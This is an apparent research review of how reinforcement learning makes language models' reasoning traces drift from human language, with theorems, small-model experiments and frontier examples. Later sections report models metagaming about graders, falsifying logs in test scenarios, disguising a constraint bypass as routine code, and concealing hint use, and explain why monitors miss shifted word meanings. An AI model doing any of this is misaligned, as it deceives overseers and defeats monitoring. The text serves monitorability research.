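Suppose a model answers the question about Sarah correctly in full sentences 60% of the time and correctly in notes 20% of the time, and gets it wrong in the remaining 20%. If we keep only the correct attempts, sentences make up 75% and notes 25%, so the ratio is still three to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering in this way gives the closest distribution, by KL divergence, of all those that are always correct. They then show that policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement, repeatedly move a model towards the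 filtered version of itself. Under certain conditions the process ends at

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of policies that always earn the reward, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent. Training picks the policy nearest to the starting point among those that always earn the reward.

A model would at first be very unlikely to produce a code like "harbor 12 harbor 4 velvet 16". If the initial probability is one in a million per attempt and the model makes 64 attempts per question, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' language experiments, the code will appear about once in 16,000 questions.

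The proof assumes that the policies a model can represent form a mathematically convenient family, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge is generally not true of neural networks. It also assumes that updates are exact or that their errors shrink quickly. A real training run learns from a limited number of attempts, so an odd word can become more common just because it happened to appear in several successful ones.

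Their experiments do support the general tendency. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success, with no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning taught the new task with less damage to the model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning did. Of four training methods compared on the science questions, the two that used the model's own attempts changed the model much less than the two that used fixed examples. Punishing wrong answers made little difference.

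One of Shenfeld and colleagues' toy tasks resembles the choice between codes. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit with the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers gave the SFT networks an arbitrary labelling, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while the reinforcement learning networks could settle on any labels that earned the reward. The reinforcement learning networks stayed closer to their original behaviour. But when the researchers chose SFT labels that matched the network's original behaviour as closely as possible, SFT preserved other abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. How close the trained network stays to its original behaviour therefore matters more than the training method.

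*Sparse but Critical* is consistent with this view. It compares models before and after RLVR and finds that training substantially changes the model's choice of next token at only a small fraction of positions. But a few changed words might be enough for a private convention if they carry important steps.

How close the nearest solution is also depends on the task. A small adjustment is enough if the starting model can almost solve the problem, but otherwise even the nearest solution may be far from anything the model used to write. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open how their result carries over to frontier models.

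### What training permits

Sullivan and Koller's three theorems concern the limits of drift, and leave aside which solutions training is likely to find. They define the language drift of a model as

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z, y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P^{HL}$ describes the traces and answers that people would give, and the average runs over questions that people would ask. They assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum length for every text. People, models and the SFT data must all give every possible trace and answer some probability, however tiny. In the reinforcement learning data, every possible answer must likewise have some probability, but they must not all be equally likely.

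They model an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, and an SFT run as any sequence of models whose fit to the example texts, measured by cross-entropy, never gets worse. Neither definition specifies a learning algorithm.

**Theorem 1.** For any starting model, the possible drift under RLVR has no upper limit:

$$\sup_{\text{RLVR runs}} LD(\pi_n) = \infty$$

To prove this, Sullivan and Koller pick the trace that people would be least likely to write for each question. They imagine an ideal model that always writes this trace and then gives the best answer. As they mix more of the ideal model into the starting model, the reward never falls, the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, and the KL divergence grows without bound.

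The ideal model would answer correctly whatever it wrote, so it needs no private convention, and its bizarre trace might contribute nothing to the answer. The proof also goes directly to the mixed model without showing that any realistic series of updates would produce it.

Even the drift measure does not necessarily indicate strange language. It is high whenever the model avoids things people would write, including when its writing is only less varied. Suppose people are equally likely to write "the total is 16" and "that makes 16", and a model chooses "the total is 16" 99.99% of the time. The drift is then about 3.9, although both sentences are good English. It goes to infinity as the model's preference approaches 100%.

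**Theorem 2.** For any starting model and any set of example data that meet the assumptions, drift under SFT has a finite limit $\gamma$:

$$\sup_{\text{SFT runs}} LD(\pi_n) \le \gamma < \infty$$

The fit to the examples can't get worse, so the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of them, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language. KL divergences don't add up like distances, so the proof also uses the largest ratio of a text's probability among people to its probability in the examples, which can be enormous. If some trace is a million times more probable among people than in the examples, the formula for $\gamma$ gives a limit of roughly a million or more, which is finite but doesn't guarantee readable traces.

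Theorems 1 and 2 compare the maximum drift each method allows, not the drift that usually happens. Sullivan and Koller note that RLVR makes drift possible without causing it, and that a particular SFT run may well drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. The theorems are therefore consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, which Sullivan and Koller cite, that reinforcement learning usually moves a model less than SFT does. Sullivan and Koller expect little drift when a model can solve a task with reasoning it already has. They suspect that drift comes with new tasks where the model has to discover new behaviour, and they tested this on three small models.

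### Whether limiting drift limits reward

Sullivan and Koller's third result has the most worrying implications. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of models with drift at most $\epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the average reward.

**Theorem 3.** For every limit $\epsilon \ge 0$ there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\delta)} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}(\epsilon)} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

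The perfect model always gives the most likely correct answer, but people sometimes give another one. The perfect model assigns that other answer zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within the limit $\epsilon$ raises the reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, since otherwise the original would not have been the best model within it. The mixture's drift is finite and serves as $\delta$.

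Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot prevent language drift while also maximising reward. But their measure covers answers as well as traces, and splits into a part for each:

$$LD(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z \mid x)\big)\right]}_{\text{trace}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(y \mid x, z) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x, z)\big)\right]}_{\text{answer}}$$

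Suppose people write sound working in plain English but slip when they copy out the result, so that 80% of their answers are right whatever they wrote before. A model produces exactly the same traces with the same frequencies, but slips less often. The trace part is zero. If the model is right with probability $p$, the answer part is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{p} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{1-p}$$

| Model's accuracy | Trace part | Answer part |
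|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 1.34 |
| 99.999999% | 0 | 3.18 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.46 to the drift, with no upper bound. A drift limit of 0.43 would therefore cap this model's accuracy at 99%, as the theorem requires. But the limit would be restricting how often the model is right, and the traces would be entirely in plain English.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, with the traces unchanged. They argue that this is still language drift because what follows from a trace is part of its meaning. They give the example of tasks that people usually fail, where most human traces contain mistakes and lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing such traces but answered correctly, its words could no longer mean what they mean to people.

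That description fits such a model, but a model could also write correct working in plain English. Suppose only 1% of people would find a sound solution to a problem, and the model writes one 99% of the time. If we count only whether a trace contains the sound solution, the model's drift is already about 4.5, even if an expert could follow every line. A new mathematical proof in ordinary prose would also show high drift. On tasks beyond most people's ability, the measure cannot distinguish unfamiliar reasoning from unfamiliar language.

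If we limit only the trace part, the theorem no longer holds. In Sullivan and Koller's setting, a model can copy the human distribution of traces exactly and still answer from the question alone, with accuracy as close to perfect as we like. This is possible because the theorems put no limit on how much a model can compute without writing. Real transformers have such a limit, so restricting their traces could reduce performance, but Theorem 3 doesn't establish that.

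The size of any such loss in performance has to be measured by experiment. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3, but they point out that DeepSeek-R1 lost some performance when its developers pushed its traces towards a single language. They also note that the loss probably varies from task to task.

### When the reasoning bypasses the trace

A trace can carry a convention only where the model's reasoning depends on what the trace says. Suppose a model works out inside its layers that 391 is composite and answers "no" regardless of what it wrote. All four entries in the earlier table would then be the same. Swapping "prime" and "composite" in the trace would not change the answer, and an observer would be wrong to look for a code in the choice of words.

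Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predicted text more accurately could do more without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of a link between text prediction and this ability.

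Recurrent depth, also called looping, is one architectural change that lets a model take more steps without writing them down. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) mathematically construct a model that loops $L$ times per token and can do the work of $L$ written steps while writing only the last. With eight loops, a calculation with forty intermediate results would leave only five in the trace. Their construction writes symbols for the states of an abstract machine, not sentences, and they did not test it on real language models.

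In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its model Astra. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. Some safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

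OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but it isn't clear that looping is responsible. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested how looping affects monitoring in Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance. They gave the models hints, sometimes told them to hide their use of the hints, and scored how often the traces revealed it. When the smaller model was told to hide its use of hints, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered its score on logic problems from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but changed little on the other five tasks. Looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

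## Do separate training runs drift apart? A controlled test

Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models many times to find out how much training changes reasoning traces in practice, and tested whether other models could follow the resulting traces. Some of those other models came from sibling runs, which makes the experiment unusually close to a cross-play test of reasoning traces.

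### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller used three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Base models are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The task was GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions. Current models solve these problems easily. Sullivan and Koller chose weak models so that a simple task that needs little compute could stand in for a frontier model's first encounter with a new kind of problem.

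The SFT runs used the worked solutions, and the RLVR runs used only the final answers. Sullivan and Koller searched for the best settings for each model and method, then repeated each best run with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. They measured accuracy on 128 problems kept out of training.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Untrained, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
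| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |

The untrained models have two scores because they rarely stopped after answering. Instead, they kept writing new questions and answering them until they reached the length limit. The RLVR grader counted only the last answer.

SFT produced more accurate Llama and Gemma models than RLVR did, but RLVR produced more accurate Qwen models. More accurate models might write clearer traces regardless of training method, so Sullivan and Koller also compared the two methods at similar accuracy. From each run of the more successful method, they picked the checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) whose accuracy was closest to that of the other method's run with the same seed.

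### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Nobody can directly calculate a model's KL divergence from human language, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. Their test, which builds partly on *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), shows a reader the beginning of a trace but hides the question. The reader guesses the answer the writer went on to give, whether or not that answer was correct. It guesses ten times per trace, first with none of the text and finally with 90% of it. For example, once the trace about Sarah's shopping gives $12 for notebooks and $4 for pens, a good reader can guess 16 without seeing the question.

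The outside readers were three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, each with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller averaged their scores, reasoning that three different models were unlikely to have drifted from human language in the same way. They then repeated the test with siblings as readers. Four RLVR Llamas read the traces of the fifth, four SFT Llamas read the traces of the fifth SFT Llama, and so on.

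At each cut, they subtracted the SFT score from the RLVR score, then summarised the ten differences as the area under a curve. A negative number means the RLVR traces were less legible.

| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outsiders | Equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Siblings | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
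| Siblings | Equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller do not say how they scaled these areas. If the axis ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's +0.56 would require an average advantage of 62 percentage points, which is implausible because hardly any reader can guess an answer from the first few words. Each cut probably counts as one unit, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average difference of less than 3 percentage points per cut and Qwen's +0.56 about 6.

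### What the drifted traces look like

The RLVR traces that Sullivan and Koller print are clumsy, but a person can read all of them. Llama began to write many stiff sentences that start with "The number of" or "The total cost of". In a problem about a 100-dollar visit to a dog groomer, it called the 100 dollars "the cost of the dog", then correctly calculated a grooming bill of 70 dollars.

In another Llama trace, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The trace calculates her number as "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right but the subtraction is backwards, perhaps because the numbers follow the order of the words "2 fewer than Aaron". In a Gemma trace, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. The trace gives "Lily's total friends" as 50 + 50 = 100, then adds 20 to get the correct joint total of 120. The arithmetic works if 100 is twice Lily's number, but "Lily's total friends" doesn't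 mean that.

If a run regularly wrote subtractions backwards and read them that way, it would have a small private convention. A single example could just as well be a mistake that happened to end in the right number. Either way, these traces are far less strange than the GPT-5 fragment, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

### New behaviour or old behaviour sharpened

Sullivan and Koller explain the difference between the models by how much each had to learn. The untrained Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but often lowered its score by going on to another question. They estimate that about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Training could therefore sharpen existing behaviour, and there was little reason for its traces to change. For Llama and Gemma, accuracy after RLVR was far above even the combined first-answer and last-answer scores, which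 they take as a clear sign of newly discovered behaviour. This fits their hypothesis that a model trying out new ways to reason on a new task will also stumble on new ways to write.

A low starting score is weak evidence that Llama's behaviour was new, though the hypothesis is plausible. Llama's combined starting score was 8%, and it made at least 64 attempts per problem in training, so it would solve an average problem about five times. Rewarding those correct attempts might be enough to raise the score to 23% without Llama discovering anything new. Comparing the trained model's traces with the untrained model's rare successes would help distinguish the two explanations.

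*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. It sorts 16 responses to each of 240 questions by their overall strategy, such as algebraic simplification or exhaustive search. The model used fewer strategies after training, but some of them had not appeared in any of its 16 responses to the same question before training. Sixteen samples could easily miss a rare strategy, so this doesn't prove that training created new ones.

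Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models for *Echo Chamber*, so they could say more about where behaviour came from. Their data contained maths solutions in two styles of code and in ordinary prose. When they trained a 150-million-parameter model on GSM8K by RLVR, it soon wrote almost everything in one of the code styles. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data moved to prose instead, which made its traces easier for most people to read. It did so even though prose was its rarest style at the start and one of the code styles was more accurate.

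Small differences could also change which style won. In one pair of runs, doubling the share of one code style in the pretraining data reversed which style won, even though the model's initial mix of styles stayed about the same. Smaller habits also became consistent, as when one model went from mixing two kinds of quotation mark to using just one. Repeating such runs with several seeds would take little compute and would show whether chance alone can change the outcome.

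Task difficulty may matter in the way Sullivan and Koller suggest. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that traces often became more useful to a monitor during the first 300 steps of RLVR, then improved less or got slightly worse. Training on very hard problems produced almost none of this benefit. However, they mainly measured whether a monitor could tell that a hint had influenced the model, and a perfectly readable trace can fail that test.

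Sullivan and Koller's evidence on novelty comes from three models, and only Qwen already knew the task. Qwen differs from the others in many other ways, and Zhao and colleagues point out that its developers have not disclosed the synthetic maths data in its pretraining. Gemma had the lowest starting accuracy but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to the task being so hard that Gemma rarely received a reward, so its weights changed little. They may be right, but the hypothesis can then explain low drift whether the task is too easy or too hard. Testing it properly would require training one model on tasks of varying difficulty.

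### Whether each run went its own way

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the siblings' scores that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in a different direction. Their experiment supports this specificity claim only weakly.

In the sibling test, RLVR models read RLVR traces and SFT models read SFT traces, so a difference in scores could come from the readers rather than the traces. Suppose that RLVR models can complete 50% of all traces and SFT models 60%, no matter which model wrote them. The RLVR siblings would then score 10 points lower even though no run had a code of its own. Comparing checkpoints of equal accuracy reduces this problem, but two models that solve equally many problems may still differ in how well they continue another model's partial solution. The SFT models may have had an advantage because they had practised continuing solutions much like the examples in the test's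 instructions. Having both kinds of sibling read both kinds of trace would separate the effect of the reader from that of the writer.

The outsiders' scores also suggest that the runs did not develop separate codes. If each run had developed its own, the siblings' loss should have been about as large as the outsiders'. But it was smaller in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, for example −0.17 against −0.24 for the best Llama checkpoints. The runs may have drifted partly in the same direction, so siblings had learned some of the same oddities. Or siblings and outsiders may differ in reading skill, since the outsiders were small models that got a different prompt. The two sets of scores are not comparable enough to show which explanation is right.

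Agreement with the writer's answer is also a rough measure of legibility. A reader who sees "2 - 25 =" and subtracts correctly will answer −23, which counts as a failure to follow the trace if the writer put something else. The RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma got most problems wrong, so their traces probably contain many places where a competent reader would continue differently from the writer. Agreement also depends on how a trace is laid out. One Gemma trace repeats the number of chicken sausages, 38, before any calculation, so the first third of it gives a reader less useful information than the first third of a solution that starts calculating sooner.

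The biggest gap in Sullivan and Koller's sibling test is the lack of a self-play score, since the test never gives a model its own traces to read. A private convention should show up as a trace that its writer can complete but its siblings can't. In an appendix, Sullivan and Koller report a similar measurement, which they used to check that the models really used their traces. They measured how likely each model was to give its original answer after seeing part of its own trace. But the model could still see the question and the siblings could not, so these results are not comparable to the siblings' scores.

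The appendix shows that the traces affected the models' answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one that the same model had written for another question, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.69 in one RLVR Llama run and 0.34 in one RLVR Gemma run. The effect was less reliable in the SFT Gemma checkpoints chosen for equal accuracy. In one, the probability fell by only 0.05, so the equal-accuracy comparison for Gemma rests partly on traces that barely affected the answers of the model that wrote them.

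*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports both within-run and cross-run results for small agents that invent signals from scratch. Across 25 seeds, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their own partners and 14.4% of the time with partners from other runs, over all 600 ordered pairings. The researchers then tried to translate between the codes by matching symbols, but their best translation left at least 77% of the gap, so the codes differed in more than their labels. Sullivan and Koller could make the same comparison for reasoning traces with the models they have already trained, by having the model from each of their five runs read all five sets of traces, including its own.

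### Other comparisons between seeds

Few other studies compare traces from runs that differ only in their seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) does so for a model taught by SFT to reason in Greek. All three runs wrote their traces in Greek, but their accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The shared language is weak evidence against drift, because two runs could both write Greek and still use some words differently. The result is more useful as a warning about noise. With accuracy varying this much, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that they would need about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Legibility may vary less than accuracy, but Sullivan and Koller had five seeds and probably smaller differences to detect.

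Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one of their Greek models further with RLVR. They did not reward it for using Greek, but 98.2% of its traces stayed in Greek. The return to a dominant language that *Cross-lingual Collapse* describes is therefore not inevitable.

Runs can also drift apart for technical reasons. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), most seeds learned to earn high rewards in games of cooperation and conflict, but a few did badly. In those runs, the probabilities that the training software assigned to the model's words no longer matched the ones used to generate them. The resulting bad updates led to language drift, and the models often stopped following the required format. A comparison of wording alone would show that these runs had diverged, but not that their odd language failed to help them earn rewards.

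### How hard it is to learn a strange code

Fabien Roger of Anthropic tried to teach models a code that nobody uses, which replaces each letter with a random name and runs the names together. Roger trained Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models by SFT on text in this code, without showing them translations. The models learned it badly, and even after training on coded questions with coded answers, their own answers were mostly gibberish once decoded. They did much better with codes that are common on the internet, such as base64 (a standard way to write computer data as text), and somewhat better with the invented code when the training data included translations.

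Roger concluded that reinforcement learning would probably not lead models to develop incomprehensible languages within a few years, because it teaches a model far less per unit of compute than SFT does. A model also gains nothing by writing in a code it can't yet read, or by learning to read a code it never writes. In Cat and Dog, a slight random bias was enough to overcome this obstacle, but a whole language needs thousands of signals.

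Roger called the experiments quick and not carefully run, and asked for replications. The training data came to only about 160 million tokens, counting repeats, and larger models or longer training might do better. Roger also could not explain why this code was so much harder than others that break text up just as awkwardly, and thought an error was possible. A critic objected that reinforcement learning would find a code that came naturally to the model rather than force an alien one on it. Roger agreed that the experiments could not rule this out. They are also weak evidence about traces in which most words are normal and a few, like "harbor", are used in a new way.

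*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) likewise finds that current models struggle to reason in ciphers. But with enough help, models can learn to reason in symbols that have no prior meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write a short string of them in place of its usual reasoning. The model performed about as well as one that reasoned in words, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

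The model began learning to use the new tokens before reinforcement learning started. In a supervised first stage, the tokens could draw on a written-out solution, while the answer could draw only on the question and the tokens, so the tokens had to carry useful information from the solution. The model then practised producing them without the solution. The researchers also forced the model to use the new tokens. Plain RLVR offers none of this help, so the result shows that a model can use such a code, but not that it would find one by itself.

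Roger also thought that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, usually wrote its traces in plain, easy English. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports instead that R1-Zero and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then answered in coherent prose.

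## Strange vocabulary in frontier models and what explains it

Some frontier models have written much stranger text than Sullivan and Koller's small models. Each frontier model comes from one training run, and its developer discloses little about that run, so outsiders cannot compare the model with others trained the same way. They have published excerpts, a few word counts and one close study of how some words changed during training.

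### Mixed languages and word salad

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which came closest to a pure test of outcome reward in a large model because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single trace, and DeepSeek reported that its reasoning was hard to read but gave no examples of the worst passages. This mixing is language drift, but it is not much of a code, because the words keep their dictionary meanings and a reader who knows both languages can follow a sentence that switches between them.

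The claim that R1-Zero also wrote plain nonsense rests largely on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by Arun Jose. Jose scored traces for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable ones. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, and its successor R1 averaged 4.30, even though DeepSeek had taken steps to make R1 more readable. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had read many of R1's traces, found them clear, and suspected a fault in the servers running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies run their own copies and sell access to them, and a badly configured copy can produce strings of unrelated words. Jose answered that the providers with readable output seemed to be running compressed versions of the model. But when nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with another provider, the traces were much more readable and the answers much more accurate.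 The jump in accuracy is hard to explain unless something was wrong with the first setup. I therefore put little weight on the R1 score, and a similar fault could have affected R1-Zero's.

That doubt does not apply to OpenAI's o3, because the company ran the model itself. While working on a chemistry question, o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade" between passages of recognisable chemistry. On the same question, R1 wrote long but ordinary sentences about which carbon atom carried the fluorine. Odd wording is also common in o3's traces. In an Apollo Research and OpenAI study of deceptive behaviour, Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared the traces with web text from 2017 and found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in the traces.

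Some of these words have a recoverable meaning. When o3 wrote that a developer's rule "overshadows" a user's instruction, it evidently meant "overrides". Others seem to be parts of set phrases. In one group of o3's traces, "marinade" occurs 114 times, and 100 of those are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Because "marinade" nearly always follows the same words, it can't have added much information to them, though the phrase as a whole may have had a function.

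METR's excerpts from GPT-5 contain several of the odd words that o3 often uses. Besides the lines that Sullivan and Koller reproduce, the excerpts include "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation", and some lines have only quotation marks where a word should be. Schoen and colleagues did not find the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released. If they had, outside researchers could have run experiments on that model to study it.

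A later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, drifted instead toward non-Latin scripts. Its system card (February 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes tests by Apollo Research in which 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A translator could handle the words that made sense, but the link with loops suggests that at least part of the increase is a symptom of degraded reasoning.

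By late 2026, complaints about OpenAI's newest models had shifted mainly away from odd words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of Astra's loss of monitorability to traces that are shorter, omit or soften the evidence a monitor needs, and are more often empty. It also reports one wording problem. In a test built around impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal modularisation of the code, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more openly wrote of bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" and does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra's description is easy to read but will probably give a reader the wrong idea of what the model did.

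### Familiar words with new meanings

The best evidence that meanings shift during reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's training on capabilities, before any safety training. It focuses on metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or watches a task when the task itself doesn't mention this. Metagaming became more frequent as training went on, even in one test where the length of the traces hardly changed.

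Schoen and Nitishinskaya used five test scenarios for their closer analysis. In one, the model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and the test is whether it will falsify the log. In another, it fills in a private survey that will decide its future powers, then has to give a safety board a copy. At successive checkpoints, they measured how often the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" each referred to something outside the scenario. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to outside oversight or feedback.

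"Redwood" spread in a similar way. After testing GPT-5, METR reported that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to organisations such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, they found the word more often than "OpenAI", usually near reasoning about deception, evaluation or alignment. In the scenario where it was most common, it appeared about once in 3,000 tokens.

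Finding common words used in a special sense took extensive manual review, whereas a simple word count had been enough to find "disclaim" and "illusions". To see why, consider some invented figures. Suppose a rare word occurs 5 times per million words on the web and 5,000 times per million in the traces. Its ratio of 1,000 puts it at the top of any list of outliers. Now suppose "reward" occurs 50 times per million on the web and 150 times per million in the traces, and 120 of those 150 uses refer to the process that trains the model. Its ratio is only 3, and hundreds of harmless words will have a higher one simply because the traces are about programming or science.

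Other automatic checks fail too. A language model will give a high probability to a sentence such as "the aggregator may reject this value" because it is fluent. The sentence may also fit the scenario, since software that collects measurements could well include an aggregator. The nearest precedent is the caption "Mike has a hat" in the experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues, which conveyed information to the trained listener that no person could see in it. A monitor can at least detect that it has failed to understand "vantage illusions parted", but "aggregator" has a reasonable interpretation that gives the monitor no reason to look for another.

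The counts do not quite establish that the words changed meaning, though. If a model reasons about its graders more often, it will also mention rewards more often, and more of those mentions will concern its own training. "Reward" would still have its usual meaning in machine learning. The case for a change in meaning is stronger for "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which people seldom use for a hidden grading process. It would be stronger still if these words had replaced "grader" in otherwise unchanged sentences, but the published counts don't show whether they did.

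Even if we accept the shift in full, it supports the claim of drift much better than the claims of arbitrariness and specificity. Hardly any of these words are arbitrary. "Watchers" is a natural name for people who may be watching, and a scoreboard shows scores. Using "Redwood", the name of a well-known safety organisation, for safety tests in general is like using "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. The case for arbitrariness would be far stronger if the model had called its graders "harbor". The evidence on specificity is mixed. METR, an outsider, took "Redwood" to mean the organisation, and OpenAI researchers with access to the training pointed out the wider use. But an outsider could probably learn that wider use from enough traces.

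"Myself" may be a better candidate. The word is unusually common in o3's traces, and Schoen thinks the model often uses it to mean the writer of the trace, as distinct from "ChatGPT", which gives the answer. Nostalgebraist had the same idea at first but found most uses interchangeable with "I" or "we". OpenAI has released too few traces to settle the question.

Even a slightly private convention can make reasoning traces hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an evaluation, because the model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. In the log scenario, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers are still trying to tell whether the model learned to behave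 well for good reasons or learned not to write down its metagaming. A monitor that didn't recognise the model's words for oversight would also report a drop in metagaming.

### What might cause the odd words

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn has collected six possible causes, which can operate together. Only some of them involve a code at all.

One explanation is that the odd vocabulary is useful shorthand. A model gives a word a narrower or different sense because this helps it solve problems in fewer tokens, and over time the new senses accumulate into something like a language. Another is that it is a leftover habit. If a model needlessly repeats a word partway through a correct solution, training reinforces the repetition too. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins twice in red socks and then always wears them. Meta's researchers saw something similar while training a coding model.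 Gibberish became rarer at first because it lowered the reward, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

Third, the words may reset the context. A person who is stuck can go for a walk, but a model can't stop writing tokens. A hundred words of filler would push the failed approach further back in its text and perhaps make a new one easier to start. Fourth, two learned routines may interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Fifth, the language may drift without direction, as it might on an isolated island, and become no more efficient. Sixth, the model may be disguising its reasoning because people are reading it. 1a3orn finds this unlikely as long as developers don't train on what the trace contains.

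1a3orn later raised inheritance as another possible explanation. Developers often prepare a new model by fine-tuning it on an older model's traces, so the new model may have picked up its odd words from them.

The explanations make different predictions, at least in principle:

| Explanation | Effect of removing the odd words | Where they should turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | With the particular steps they stand for, and more under length penalties |
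| Leftover habit | Little or none | After the kinds of reasoning they once happened to accompany |
| Resetting of context | Accuracy falls, unless other filler takes their place | After long, unproductive stretches |
| Interference | Little, or accuracy improves | In tasks that call on two routines at once |
| Undirected drift | Accuracy falls if the words carry meaning | Everywhere, with different words in each run |
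| Concealment | Accuracy falls if the task needs the hidden reasoning | Around misconduct, or when the model expects a monitor |
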